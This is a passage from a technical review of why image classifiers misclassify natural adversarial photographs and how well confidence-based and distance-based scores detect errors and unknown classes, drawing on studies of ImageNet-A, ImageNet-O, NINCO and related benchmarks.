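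The natural explanation is that the images are scattered, each misplaced in its own way, and the construction of ImageNet-A makes such scatter likely. The set has 37.5 images per class on average, and its shortlist allowed at most 15 images of one class to be mistaken for the same wrong class, so the errors of an average class must involve at least three wrong classes. Fine-tuning also used only about 30 images per class. A collection without the cap might instead contain large groups of similar errors that a network could learn to correct.

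The way ImageNet-A was built also affects where its images land. The filter's 15% limit on the true class's probability would usually remove an image just past the boundary between its own class and one other. In the table above, it would have removed the image at (2.1, 0), whose true class has a probability of 0.40, and kept the one at (3.6, 0.3). An image between many classes could still pass, because each class would get a small share of the probability. ImageNet-A therefore probably contains fewer near misses than a random sample of errors, and it cannot be used to measure how often ordinary errors land in each place.

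Other networks also give the true class a low rank. In Borji's test of ten networks on 11 classes of ImageNet-A, the true class was among the top five predictions for only about 15% of the images.

### The layer at which neighbours settle on a label

Some hard images have neighbours from their own class at first and from another class in later layers, while others have neighbours from the wrong class from the start. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, use prediction depth to distinguish these cases. They find an image's 30 nearest training images at the input, after each of a series of layers, and after the softmax, and take the most common label at each point. The prediction depth is the earliest point from which this label always matches the network's final prediction.

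For example, suppose the neighbours of an image at points 0 to 5 indicate cat, dog, lynx, dog, lynx and lynx, and the network predicts "lynx". The prediction depth is 4 rather than 2, because the neighbours at point 3 indicate dog. The definition uses the predicted class, not the true one, so a wrong prediction can have a low depth.

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 90% of the training images. Each image was therefore in the training data of some networks and held out from others, and its average depth could differ between the two cases. A low depth in training means the image is easy to connect with other images of its labelled class. When the image is held out, a low depth means the network reaches its prediction in an early layer, whether or not that prediction is correct. The table gives the four extreme combinations, with examples from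 the class "bird".

| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Path through the layers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | with the true class throughout | small garden birds |
| Low | High | with a wrong class throughout | birds flying in a blue sky, read as aeroplanes |
| High | Low | with the true class early, a wrong one late | ostriches |
| High | High | no clear class early, often a wrong one late | unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird |

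The flying birds are the worst case for a distance-based score. Their neighbours are images of aeroplanes in both early and late layers, and different networks tend to make the same error. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which counts disagreeing labels across layers, would find little disagreement and give the wrong label high credibility. It has a better chance of detecting the error with the ostriches, because the labels of their neighbours in early layers contradict the final prediction.

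Late layers can override what earlier ones indicate. When Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, these images' neighbours in the middle layers of a VGG-16 still tended to come from their original classes. In the later layers, the neighbours increasingly shared the images' random labels.

For images like the ostriches, going back to an earlier layer can undo the error. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 most extreme cases and replaced the network's prediction with the label of the neighbours at layer 4, which raised accuracy from 25% to 98%. But choosing those images required their depth in training, and therefore their true labels, so nobody would know which images to correct at test time. For most images, predictions that settle early are more likely to be right than those that settle late, but images like the flying birds are exceptions.

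Baldock and colleagues used only datasets of small images and did not measure how common each kind is among natural adversarial photographs. The small gain from earlier layers on ImageNet-A suggests that cases like the ostriches are a minority there. If they were common, a linear probe on an earlier layer should have recovered more of them.

### The path of perturbed images

Perturbed adversarial images follow a more regular path through the network. Because the perturbation barely changes the pixels, the first layers still place the image near its correctly classified original. Any large move towards the wrong class has to happen in later layers.

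Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, followed this movement in two networks for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. For images that an attack had moved from class o to class p, they searched each hidden layer for the k nearest training images, considering only these two classes. They then computed

r = kₒ / k

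where kₒ is the number of neighbours from the original class. An r of 1 means that all the neighbours have the true label, and an r of 0 that all have the wrong one.

r was usually high in the first layers, and how far it fell in later layers depended on the attack. One attack looks for the most misleading image within a small limit on the change to each pixel. In the CIFAR-10 network and one of the digit networks, almost all the neighbours of this attack's images eventually came from the wrong class. Two other attacks look for the smallest total change that causes an error. Near the last hidden layer, their images often still had more neighbours from the true class, even though the network mislabelled them.

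Where a perturbed image lands depends partly on the attacker's objective. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes should leave the image close to the boundary, while one that keeps maximising the error can push it well into the wrong region. A trust score that detects the first kind of attack may miss the second.

Pócoš and colleagues also generated noise patterns that the networks assigned to a class with at least 95% probability. In feature space, perturbed photographs mixed with ordinary test images, but the noise patterns lay apart. This fits the argument for OpenMax, whose strongest examples were artificial images that people cannot recognise. Such images tend to land far from all classes, in a region that may contain few natural photographs.

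Perturbed images also tend to end up in a class that the network already ranked highly for the original image. Ozbulak, Van Messem and Pintor (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied perturbed images that fooled a second network as well as the one they were made for. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was one of the top five classes for the original photograph. For ImageNet-A images, the true class is usually missing from the top five, so most errors on them are probably not swaps between two top-ranked classes.

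This difference matters for methods that check several layers. Papernot and McDaniel argued that some layer must move a misclassified image from the right class towards the wrong one. The evidence supports this for perturbed images and for cases like the ostriches. But a natural photograph can resemble the wrong class in its colours, textures and background from the first layer onwards, in which case these methods may have no such move to detect.

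### How background displaces an image

A simple calculation shows how a clear photograph of one class could land deep inside another. ResNet-50 averages its last maps over 49 positions, so each position has the same weight in the final features. Suppose that positions showing the object would give the mean of class A, at (0, 0), and positions showing the background would give the mean of class B, at (4, 0). If the object fills a tenth of the picture, the first coordinate of the image is

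0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

This is the first coordinate of the misread image in the example. Cropping the picture until the object fills 80% of it lowers the coordinate to 0.8 and puts the image back among those of class A. Real backgrounds are rarely this uniform, and a cluttered one may pull the features towards several classes and leave the image between them. In either case, removing background should correct many errors.

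Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tested this explanation after noticing that objects in ImageNet-A are often small and the backgrounds cluttered or unusual. They first applied Grad-CAM to 100 random ImageNet-A images. Grad-CAM marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a class score. The network, a ResNeXt-50, classified 6% of the images correctly. In about 70% of the misclassified images, the marked area for the predicted class did not overlap with the object.

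The network labelled a stingray "volcano" with a probability of 0.88, mostly because of its surroundings, and a garter snake on stony ground "stone wall" with a probability of 0.32. When Li and colleagues ran Grad-CAM for the true class instead, the map often highlighted the object. The network had probably picked up some evidence for the right class, but the rest of the picture outweighed it. Experiments that change the background are more convincing, because Li and colleagues judged the overlap between map and object by eye, and Grad-CAM maps are only a rough guide to what determines a prediction.

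They ran two such experiments. In one, they turned classifiers into object detectors, which propose boxes around possible objects and label each box, and used the label with the highest confidence as the prediction. In the other, ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects in ImageNet-A, and the classifiers received only the contents of the boxes. The volunteers removed 127 images that had objects from several classes or that they could not recognise even with the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

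| Network | Whole image | Whole image, enlarged | Detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 22.3 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | – | 45.7 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | – | 54.0 | 59.6 |

AdvProp is a training method that adds perturbed images to the training data. Enlarging the whole image improved accuracy a little, but locating the object improved it much more. The fairest comparison for the ResNeXt-101 detector is with the enlarged images, since both used a resolution of 800 by 600. In that comparison, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 22.3%.

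Part of that gain may come from the detector's additional training on just the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, rather than from better location. The EfficientNet results avoid this problem because the ResNeXt-101 detector only proposed boxes, up to 20 per image, and the unchanged EfficientNet labelled them. The gain was smaller, at 7.6 points without AdvProp and 9.3 with it, but it is better evidence that background caused the errors.

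Cropping by hand also makes the object larger, because the classifier scales its input to a fixed size. To separate this effect from that of removing the background, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 each crop at roughly the size the object had in the whole image. Accuracy was 16.9%, compared with 25.2% when the crops were enlarged. Removing the background therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement and the larger object for the rest. The total improvement is slightly exaggerated because accuracy started at zero, and almost any change to images selected with a ResNet-50 would let it get a few right.

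In Borji's smaller cropping test, with 393 images, average accuracy rose in every class even though the crops had a low resolution.

### How much depends on the frame

Choosing a better frame automatically is harder, because the right frame differs from image to image. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried 324 versions of each image, combining 36 scales with nine positions. ResNet-50 labelled 0.21% of ImageNet-A images correctly with the standard frame, and 66.68% correctly in at least one of the 324 versions.

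Random guessing could match this figure. With 200 classes and 324 attempts per image, a random guesser would be expected to hit the right class more than once, and Taesiri and colleagues put the random baseline at 100%. ResNet-50's result with the 36 most useful versions is more informative, at 55.68% compared with a random baseline of 18%, so many of the successes are probably not due to chance. Both results are upper bounds, since picking the successful version requires knowing the true label.

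A single fixed zoom avoids this problem because it gives the network no extra guesses. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A image and kept only its centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. (The standard-frame figure differs slightly from the one above.) The zoom helps because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the centre, which Taesiri and colleagues criticise as a bias of the set. A network can improve its score by favouring the centre of the picture, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

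Zooming in does not help every network. CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, scored 71.28% on ImageNet-A with the standard frame and did not improve with a fixed central zoom. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that it needs some background to recognise an object. Yet it labelled 97.16% of the images correctly in at least one of 36 frames. ResNet-50 mislabelled about 44% of the images in all 36.

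### Errors that come from the object

Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus from the cropped images to study errors that background cannot explain. They removed images with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 classified correctly after cropping. They then reframed the rest so that the object filled about as much of the picture as is usual for its class in ImageNet. Reframing raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, one of the best networks of the time, from 35.5% to 49.6% on the resulting 3,286 images, but the network still misclassified about half of them.

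People did better than the network. Li and colleagues showed four adults 600 ImageNet training images, then tested them on 200 ordinary validation images. Two scored below 90% and took no further part. The other two correctly classified 79.5% and 76.7% of 600 images from ImageNet-A-Plus. These were only two people, selected for their performance, and neither could recognise 47 of the images. Still, the gap of almost 30 points is too large to be explained by unclear photographs alone, since the network was tested on the same kind of images.

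Li and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the objects themselves, including their pose, lighting, texture and partial occlusion. ResNet-50 labelled a chameleon "lynx" and a red fox "flamingo", perhaps because of their unusual shapes. The cropping experiment supports this explanation. In 2,140 images, the object spanned more than half of the picture's width or height, so there was less background to remove. ResNet-50 correctly classified 11.9% of the unenlarged crops from these images, compared with 23.8% for objects that spanned between a quarter and half of the picture.

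## When unknown objects land among known classes

Unlike a misread image of a known class, a photograph of a class absent from training has no correct answer among the classifier's labels, so the only right response is to reject it. Rejection would be easy if the outlier premise held and such photographs landed away from every known class. ImageNet-O is a hard test of that premise because a ResNet-50 assigned every unknown object in it to a known class with high confidence.

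### Confidence scores on ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues treated a low MSP as a sign of an unknown object. They mixed the 2,000 ImageNet-O images with 10,000 ordinary validation images, 50 from each of the 200 known classes. Unknown images made up a sixth of the total, so random guessing would give an AUPR of 16.67%. A ResNet-50 reached 16.20%. The worst possible ranking, with every known image flagged before any unknown one, would give about 9%, so the MSP ranked the images almost at random.

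Other networks did little better. VGG-16 reached an AUPR of 16.58%, DenseNet-121 16.11% and ResNet-152 18.0%. DeiT-base did best, with 24.8%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its AUPR to 21.86%, but ImageNet-21K also contains some ImageNet-O images.

Three alternative scores hardly helped. An extra branch trained to estimate the network's confidence had an AUPR of 14.3%. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability changed the AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8% for DenseNet-121 and from 20.5% to 20.6% for a large ResNeXt. Training a ResNet-50 to predict how far an image has been rotated, and using that task as a further signal, left its AUPR at 16.2%.

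None of these scores measures distance in feature space, and the way the images were selected worked directly against the MSP. A ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An unknown image can therefore have the logits of a typical school bus while its features lie far from those of every school bus. Near-random results from confidence scores do not show that the features of unknown images lie among those of known classes.

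### Distance-based scores on the same images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, tested several scores that use the features directly. Their Residual score relies on the fact that training features vary much more in some directions than in others. It keeps the directions with the most variation (1,000 of them for the main network) and measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them:

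R(h) = ‖h − Ph‖

Here P projects onto the directions kept, after a shift of the origin that removes the constants bₖ from the logits. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines this residual with the logits:

V(h) = α R(h) − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The constant α puts the residual on the same scale as the largest logit of an average training image. A high V means that the image has a large residual, low logits or both, and so is more likely to be unknown.

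The table shows results for BiT, a 101-layer variant of ResNet trained only on the standard ImageNet images. For comparison, the table includes OpenImage-O, a set of 17,632 Flickr photographs that people judged to lie outside the ImageNet classes. These photographs were chosen without regard to any classifier's mistakes.

| Score | AUROC, OpenImage-O | AUROC, ImageNet-O | FPR95, ImageNet-O (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
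| MSP | 0.842 | 0.571 | 96.9 |
| Energy | 0.848 | 0.636 | 96.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.831 | 0.804 | 70.1 |
| Residual | 0.806 | 0.816 | 65.5 |
| ViM | 0.915 | 0.839 | 61.5 |

The MSP's AUROC is 0.27 lower on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O, while the Mahalanobis score's is only 0.03 lower. The two sets differ in more than how their images were selected, but every score was tested on the same images. The most likely explanation is that selecting images by confidence made the confidence scores much less effective but had little effect on the distance-based scores. On OpenImage-O, the plain distance-based scores have no advantage over the MSP.

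Many ImageNet-O images land close enough to known classes to be accepted, although the AUPR of 16.20% does not show that they sit in the middle of those classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the Mahalanobis score accepted 70% of the unknown ones. Results were similar for RepVGG, another convolutional network trained only on the standard images, with an AUROC of 0.767 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.617 for the MSP.

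A vision transformer did much better, with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.928. But it had trained on ImageNet-21K, so ImageNet-O was not a fair test.

The choice of layer also matters. Wang and colleagues used only the final features for the Mahalanobis score. Adding earlier layers had helped Lee and colleagues on small images, but when Wang and colleagues added them on BiT, the score's average AUROC over four test sets fell from 0.87 to 0.56.

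### Known objects in the test sets

A detector may also appear to fail on an image labeled unknown because the image contains a known object. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They found objects from the 1,000 known classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O sample, 59.5% of the Places sample and 25.6% of the textures sample. The rate was 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for a set of iNaturalist plants.

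Some of these objects appear because two class names overlap. For instance, ImageNet-O has a class of analytical balances, and "scale" is a known class. Others appear by accident, such as a plate under a table knife. Known objects also appeared in 26.9% of the sample from the 360 unknown categories in the OpenMax experiments, so some of the acceptances counted as OpenMax's errors may have been correct.

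The fault penalises good classifiers most. In one photograph, the main object is a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the usual evaluation counts as an error. A ResNet-50 labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counts as a success.

Removing such images improves the measured performance of every detector, especially distance-based ones. Species is a set of wildlife photographs, and 57% of a sample from it showed known objects. Cleaning the set lowered the share of images that a vision transformer wrongly accepted by 25.6 percentage points with the MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score. Earlier comparisons on such sets therefore understated how well distance-based detectors work.

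Even after this correction, however, the ImageNet-O results don't support the outlier premise. If 20.2% of the whole set shows known objects and the Mahalanobis score accepted all of those images, it must still have accepted about 62% of the rest to reach its total of 70%. The same calculation gives 52% for ViM.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO set to avoid the problem, checking each of its 5,879 images by hand. The Mahalanobis score, used with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, had the lowest average error on NINCO's 64 classes. For almost every network they tested, the best score used the features directly. But the k-th-neighbour score did much worse than the MSP on that transformer, and the Mahalanobis score often did worse than other scores on other networks.

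Results also varied widely around the average. The best detector accepts 95% of images from known classes, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers tend to label "sea lion". It also accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders, 84% of the doughnuts (often labelled "bagel") and 73% of the chicken quesadillas (often labelled "burrito"). Most people can tell a doughnut from a bagel, though the fur seals and spiders are hard for people too.

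An image can look nothing like the training images to a person and still have features close to theirs, so distance can fail to flag it. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detection scores on simple artificial images, such as uniformly black, white or grey ones. With a ConvNeXt network trained on the standard ImageNet images, the Mahalanobis score accepted all of the black, white and grey images, while the MSP accepted none. Of 26 networks, at least 21 failed several of these tests with the Mahalanobis score, and the same was true of relative Mahalanobis and ViM.

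### Far away or new?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these failures have a common cause. A distance-based score measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, but the user wants to know whether the image comes from a different source, such as a new class. The score can therefore miss a new object with ordinary features or flag a known object with unusual ones.

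A simple calculation shows the difference even when the features are informative. Li and colleagues use an example with a single feature, in which known images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and unknown images one with mean 2, both with variance 1. If both kinds are equally common, the odds that an image at x is unknown are

p(x | unknown) / p(x | known) = exp(2x − 2)

The odds are 7.4 to 1 that an image at x = 2 is unknown, and about 400 to 1 that an image at x = −2 is known. Both points are equally far from the mean of the known images, x = 0, so ranking by distance gives them the same score. Ranking by x gives an AUROC of 0.92, while ranking by distance from the mean gives 0.86.

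The better ranking requires knowing on which side the unknown images lie. Without that knowledge, distance is a sensible default, and it is the right one if unknown images are spread evenly, as Sun and colleagues assumed in their proof. Li and colleagues object that real unknown objects are not spread evenly.

Li and colleagues' clearest demonstration is a ResNet-18 trained only on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The Mahalanobis score separated images of dogs from these known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the two main directions of the feature space, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. As with the school bus and the excavator, training had not rewarded the network for learning the difference between them.

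This is an extreme case, because a network can separate three classes with very few distinctions. It does not show whether a network with a thousand classes, more than a hundred of them dog breeds, has the same weakness.

### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues distinguished two ways distance can fail. The features may not contain the difference between known and unknown images, or they may contain it in a form that distance does not measure. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, using unknown images from three sources. The hardest was ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

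Li and colleagues measured missing information with an oracle, a linear classifier that sorts new images into known and unknown groups. Unlike a real detector, the oracle trains on the features of both groups. They attribute its error (1 minus its AUROC) to indistinguishable features. On the harder sets, the oracle could not separate the groups cleanly.

They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the features, but that is too strong, because a linear classifier can only divide the space with a flat boundary. If known images lie between −1 and 1 on a single feature, and half the unknown ones lie at −3 and half at 3, no flat boundary separates the two groups, but distance from zero does so perfectly. The oracle gives a good estimate of how much information the features hold, but not a strict limit.

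Irrelevant features are the other source of error. Suppose all features are independent Gaussians, and unknown images differ from known ones by three standard deviations in one feature and not at all in 99 others. Distance computed from the informative feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.97. With all 100 features, the squared distance averages 100 for known images, with a standard deviation of about 14, and 109 for unknown images. The AUROC drops to about 0.67 because random variation in the other 99 features obscures the difference.

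To estimate the size of this effect, Li and colleagues found the directions in which known and unknown images together vary most. They then computed the Mahalanobis score from the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these, whichever worked best. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

But choosing the directions required the unknown images. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images. No single set of features works for every kind of unknown object, so a detector built before the unknown objects appear has to keep many features that turn out to be irrelevant.

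In another experiment, they fitted one Gaussian cluster to each class in the features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis score does. They then gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The clusters fitted the known images less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved at every step. A more accurate description of where known images lie therefore does not necessarily improve detection.

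Larger networks reduce both kinds of error only slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, and the best practical score was well below the oracle's. Li and colleagues take this as proof that scale does not solve the problem. The result also shows that the network's features contained most of the necessary information, since an oracle with an AUROC close to 0.95 can separate most of the images. For such networks, the main difficulty is knowing which features to use.

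Using confidence instead does not avoid the problem. An MSP threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2. Confidence also falls for ordinary photographs that contain several known objects, because more than one label is right. When Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of only around 0.6.

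### When training keeps only class-separating directions

The dog experiment suggests that training can remove the differences a distance-based score needs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about networks trained on a single domain, where all the classes share one visual setting, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite images. If every training image looks like a slide, that look does not help to tell the classes apart, so nothing in training pushes the network to preserve it.

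The means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions. Suppose P projects onto such class-separating directions and I is the identity matrix. The squared distance between two images then splits into a part inside those directions and a part outside them:

‖h − h′‖² = ‖P(h − h′)‖² + ‖(I − P)(h − h′)‖²

The outside part can be no larger than 2‖(I − P)h‖² + 2‖(I − P)h′‖². If training has compressed the features so much that the average of ‖(I − P)h‖² is at most τ² for known and unknown images alike, the outside part averages at most 4τ². The theorem extends this to nearest-neighbour scores:

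W₁(known scores, unknown scores) ≤ L(ε + 4τ²)

W₁ is the smallest average change that would turn one set of scores into the other. L is a constant of at most 1, and ε measures how much known and unknown images differ inside the class-separating directions. If both ε and τ are small, the two sets of scores are almost the same.

The Mahalanobis score divides by the variance in each direction, which magnifies small differences where known images vary little. Suppose known images have a standard deviation of 0.01 in an outside direction and an unknown image is displaced by 0.1. The displacement adds 0.1²/0.01² = 100 to the squared distance, which is easy to detect. But implementations often add a small constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.01, the same displacement adds only about 1. Yang and colleagues point out that this limits what the score can recover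 from the compressed directions.

The theorem has a weakness as an explanation of failure, because it limits the absolute difference between scores, while detection depends on the difference relative to their spread. If all known images scored between 0 and 0.001 and all unknown ones between 0.01 and 0.011, W₁ would be tiny but the ranking would be perfect. Yang and colleagues describe their bounds as diagnostic and do not claim that they are tight. In 38 of the 40 comparisons they made, unknown images had more of their features outside the main directions than known images did, so a small signal remained, but ordinary distances captured it poorly.

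The theorem also does not directly cover the ImageNet results. Yang and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fall outside the single-domain setting because their classes come from many visual domains. The Residual score supports this distinction. It uses only the part of the features outside the main directions, and it separated ImageNet-O images from known ones with an AUROC of 0.816 on BiT, so training on ImageNet had evidently left useful differences in that part.

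On six of the eight single-domain datasets that Yang and colleagues studied, the features were severely compressed, varying in about as many directions as there were classes. They describe full neural collapse, the extreme case of this compression, as ideal for classification but catastrophic for detecting unknown images. Premises 1 and 3 of the argument from clustering to trust can therefore conflict.

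Features that keep more detail help mainly with images from other domains. With unaltered DINOv2 features, the false acceptance rate was 1.09% for those images, such as a photograph among tissue slides, but 81.21% for images from new classes within the same domain, such as a slide of an unfamiliar type of tissue.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain how scores can detect unknown objects even if networks learn little about what lies outside their classes. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) explains that, under this hypothesis, successful scores detect the absence of familiar features rather than recognising new ones.

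Suppose a network has three features, which respond to yellow paint, rows of windows and wheels. A typical school bus is at (5, 5, 5). A jellyfish activates none of the features, so it is at (0, 0, 0), 8.7 units from the bus, and is easy to reject. A yellow excavator on wheels might be at (5, 1, 5), only 4 units away. No feature responds to the digging arm that makes it new, so the arm doesn't affect the distance. A school bus half hidden behind a wall might be at (2, 2, 5), which is 4.2 units away, so any threshold that rejects the excavator also rejects this bus.

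The hypothesis predicts that unknown objects that share many features with a known class will be mistaken for members of it, and that known objects with hidden parts will be mistaken for new ones. The fur seals and doughnuts in NINCO fit the first prediction, and Dietterich and Guyer investigated hidden parts as a cause of false alarms. The hypothesis would also explain why Sun and colleagues found shorter feature vectors for unknown images, since an object with few familiar features produces little activation.

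*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports further results that favour the familiarity hypothesis. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, unknown photographs were harder to detect after resizing, which keeps the whole object in view, than after cropping, which breaks it up. But under the outlier premise, one would also expect fragments to lie farther from the known classes than whole objects do, so these results don't show that the familiarity hypothesis is better.

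Attacks on the scores are more informative, because an attacker can deliberately add or remove familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that small computed changes could very easily raise the logit of some class and hide an unknown object. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested this on a small network with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, using the largest logit as the score. One-step changes designed to raise the score pushed its median above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but changes designed to lower it could not push the median below the 1st percentile.

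Altering only the unknown images lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.12 with one-step changes and to 0.01 with repeated ones. Altering only the known images to lower their scores gave 0.34 and 0.06. Making an unknown object look familiar is therefore easier than making a known one look new, as the hypothesis suggests. These results come from perturbed images and one small network, so they show that the scores depend on familiar features but not how often natural objects have those features.

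Missing features may not explain every failure, because the network may compute evidence that an object is new and then discard it in a later step. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small weights in the last layer discard this evidence. They argue that the network multiplies some features by weights close to zero to separate the known classes, which also suppresses information about whether an object is known. They found that detection improved when a score used the features both before and after this weighting. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) addresses the harder case, in which the features capture the novelty poorly, and reports that methods based only on familiar features then consistently miss anomalies.

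### Whether better classifiers solve the problem

Vaze and colleagues were more optimistic in 2022. According to Enevoldsen and colleagues, Vaze's team found that progress in rejecting unknown classes was correlated with better accuracy on the known ones and did not necessarily come from better rejection methods. With an accurate classifier, simple scores such as the MSP or the largest logit matched or beat more specialised methods. If this holds generally, training better classifiers is enough to improve detection.

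Later measurements partly support the correlation. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the MSP's AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, results on ImageNet-OOD varied much more, and the best came from networks trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar trend for the MSP on NINCO. But when they paired each network with its best detector, the relation with accuracy disappeared, and all the networks trained only on the standard ImageNet images performed roughly the same. Some of the most accurate networks they tested, including several trained first on images and text, were surprisingly poor at detection.

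Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of their sample from the harder ImageNet benchmark that Vaze and colleagues built, and in 53.4% of their sample from the easier one. These objects should weaken the correlation rather than explain it, because a better classifier is more likely to recognise them and be penalised for it.

The correlation is also compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, because AUROC can rise while the confidences of the unknown images stay the same. Suppose two unknown images have confidences of 0.6 and 0.8, and three known ones have 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The known image has the higher confidence in three of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. If better training raises the known images' confidences to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the AUROC becomes 0.83. In that case, higher accuracy helps to detect unknown objects in general but does little for those that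 closely resemble a known class.

Training on finer distinctions seems to help with close resemblances. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training first on ImageNet-21K improved feature-based detection more than the gain in accuracy would predict, and the benefit was not noticeably greater for NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K. For example, the best detector accepted nearly all the Galápagos fur seals, but a vision transformer that classifies images into the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of them correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions.

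## How much error detection is lost when clustering fails

A misclassified school bus or an unfamiliar excavator can fall among training images of the wrong class, and a distance-based score will then accept the wrong label. How much error detection is lost depends on the task. Researchers use the same scores for three tasks, and one may require accepting an image that another requires rejecting.

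### Three tasks for the same score

Error detection on known classes means accepting a school bus labelled "school bus" and rejecting one labelled "lorry". Unknown-class detection means rejecting an excavator if the classifier has no such class. Change detection means identifying pictures that come from different conditions, whatever they show. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates unknown-class detection with a bicycle that the system has no category for, and change detection with a system running at night, when the categories may be familiar but accuracy is likely to drop.

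The table gives the correct decision for five kinds of image under each task.

| Image | Errors on known classes | Unknown classes | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, right label | accept | accept | accept |
| Ordinary, wrong label | reject | accept | accept |
| ImageNet-A, right label | accept | accept | reject |
| ImageNet-A, wrong label | reject | accept | reject |
| ImageNet-O | not covered | reject | accept |

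Suppose a classifier correctly labels an ImageNet-A photograph of a garter snake on stony ground, and a distance-based score places the photograph far from all training images. A single score with a single threshold can't handle this photograph correctly for both error detection and change detection. Rejecting it is a false alarm for error detection because the label is right, but a success for change detection because ImageNet-A as a whole differs from the training data.

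The term "OOD detection" obscures this conflict. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defines it as detecting test images from a different distribution, where the meaning of "distribution" depends on the application. In practice, most work takes a different distribution to mean new classes. The survey also offers a definition based on the classifier, under which the images to detect are those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

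Researchers disagree most about how detectors should treat images of known classes in changed conditions. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), a handful of studies accept all such images and some others reject all of them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues for accepting them, since a model is supposed to generalise beyond its training data, and reports that detectors get much worse when a test includes these images. It also finds that a simple statistical model of low-level features detects changed conditions almost perfectly, so detecting them may not require a classifier's feature space.

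Classifier outputs are also poorly suited to detecting changed conditions because, as Li and colleagues point out, convolutional networks and data augmentation are designed to keep predictions the same when conditions change. A classifier that handles night-time pictures well should give much the same probabilities at night as by day, so its confidence indicates little about the change. Li and colleagues also found that training a network to be uncertain about outliers often made it generalise worse to changed conditions.

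Detectors built to flag unknown classes also react to changed image conditions. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared seven of them on photographs of unknown classes and on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs that the classifier still labelled correctly. These corrupted images tended to score as low as the unknown objects, or lower, so rejecting a large share of the unknown objects also meant rejecting many correct predictions.

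*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) used subsets of ImageNet-21K to vary differences in class and differences in conditions separately. Detection worked best when the classes differed a lot and the conditions only a little. From the smallest class difference to the largest, the AUROC of most methods rose by nearly 40%. The class difference had little effect on GradNorm and RankFeat.
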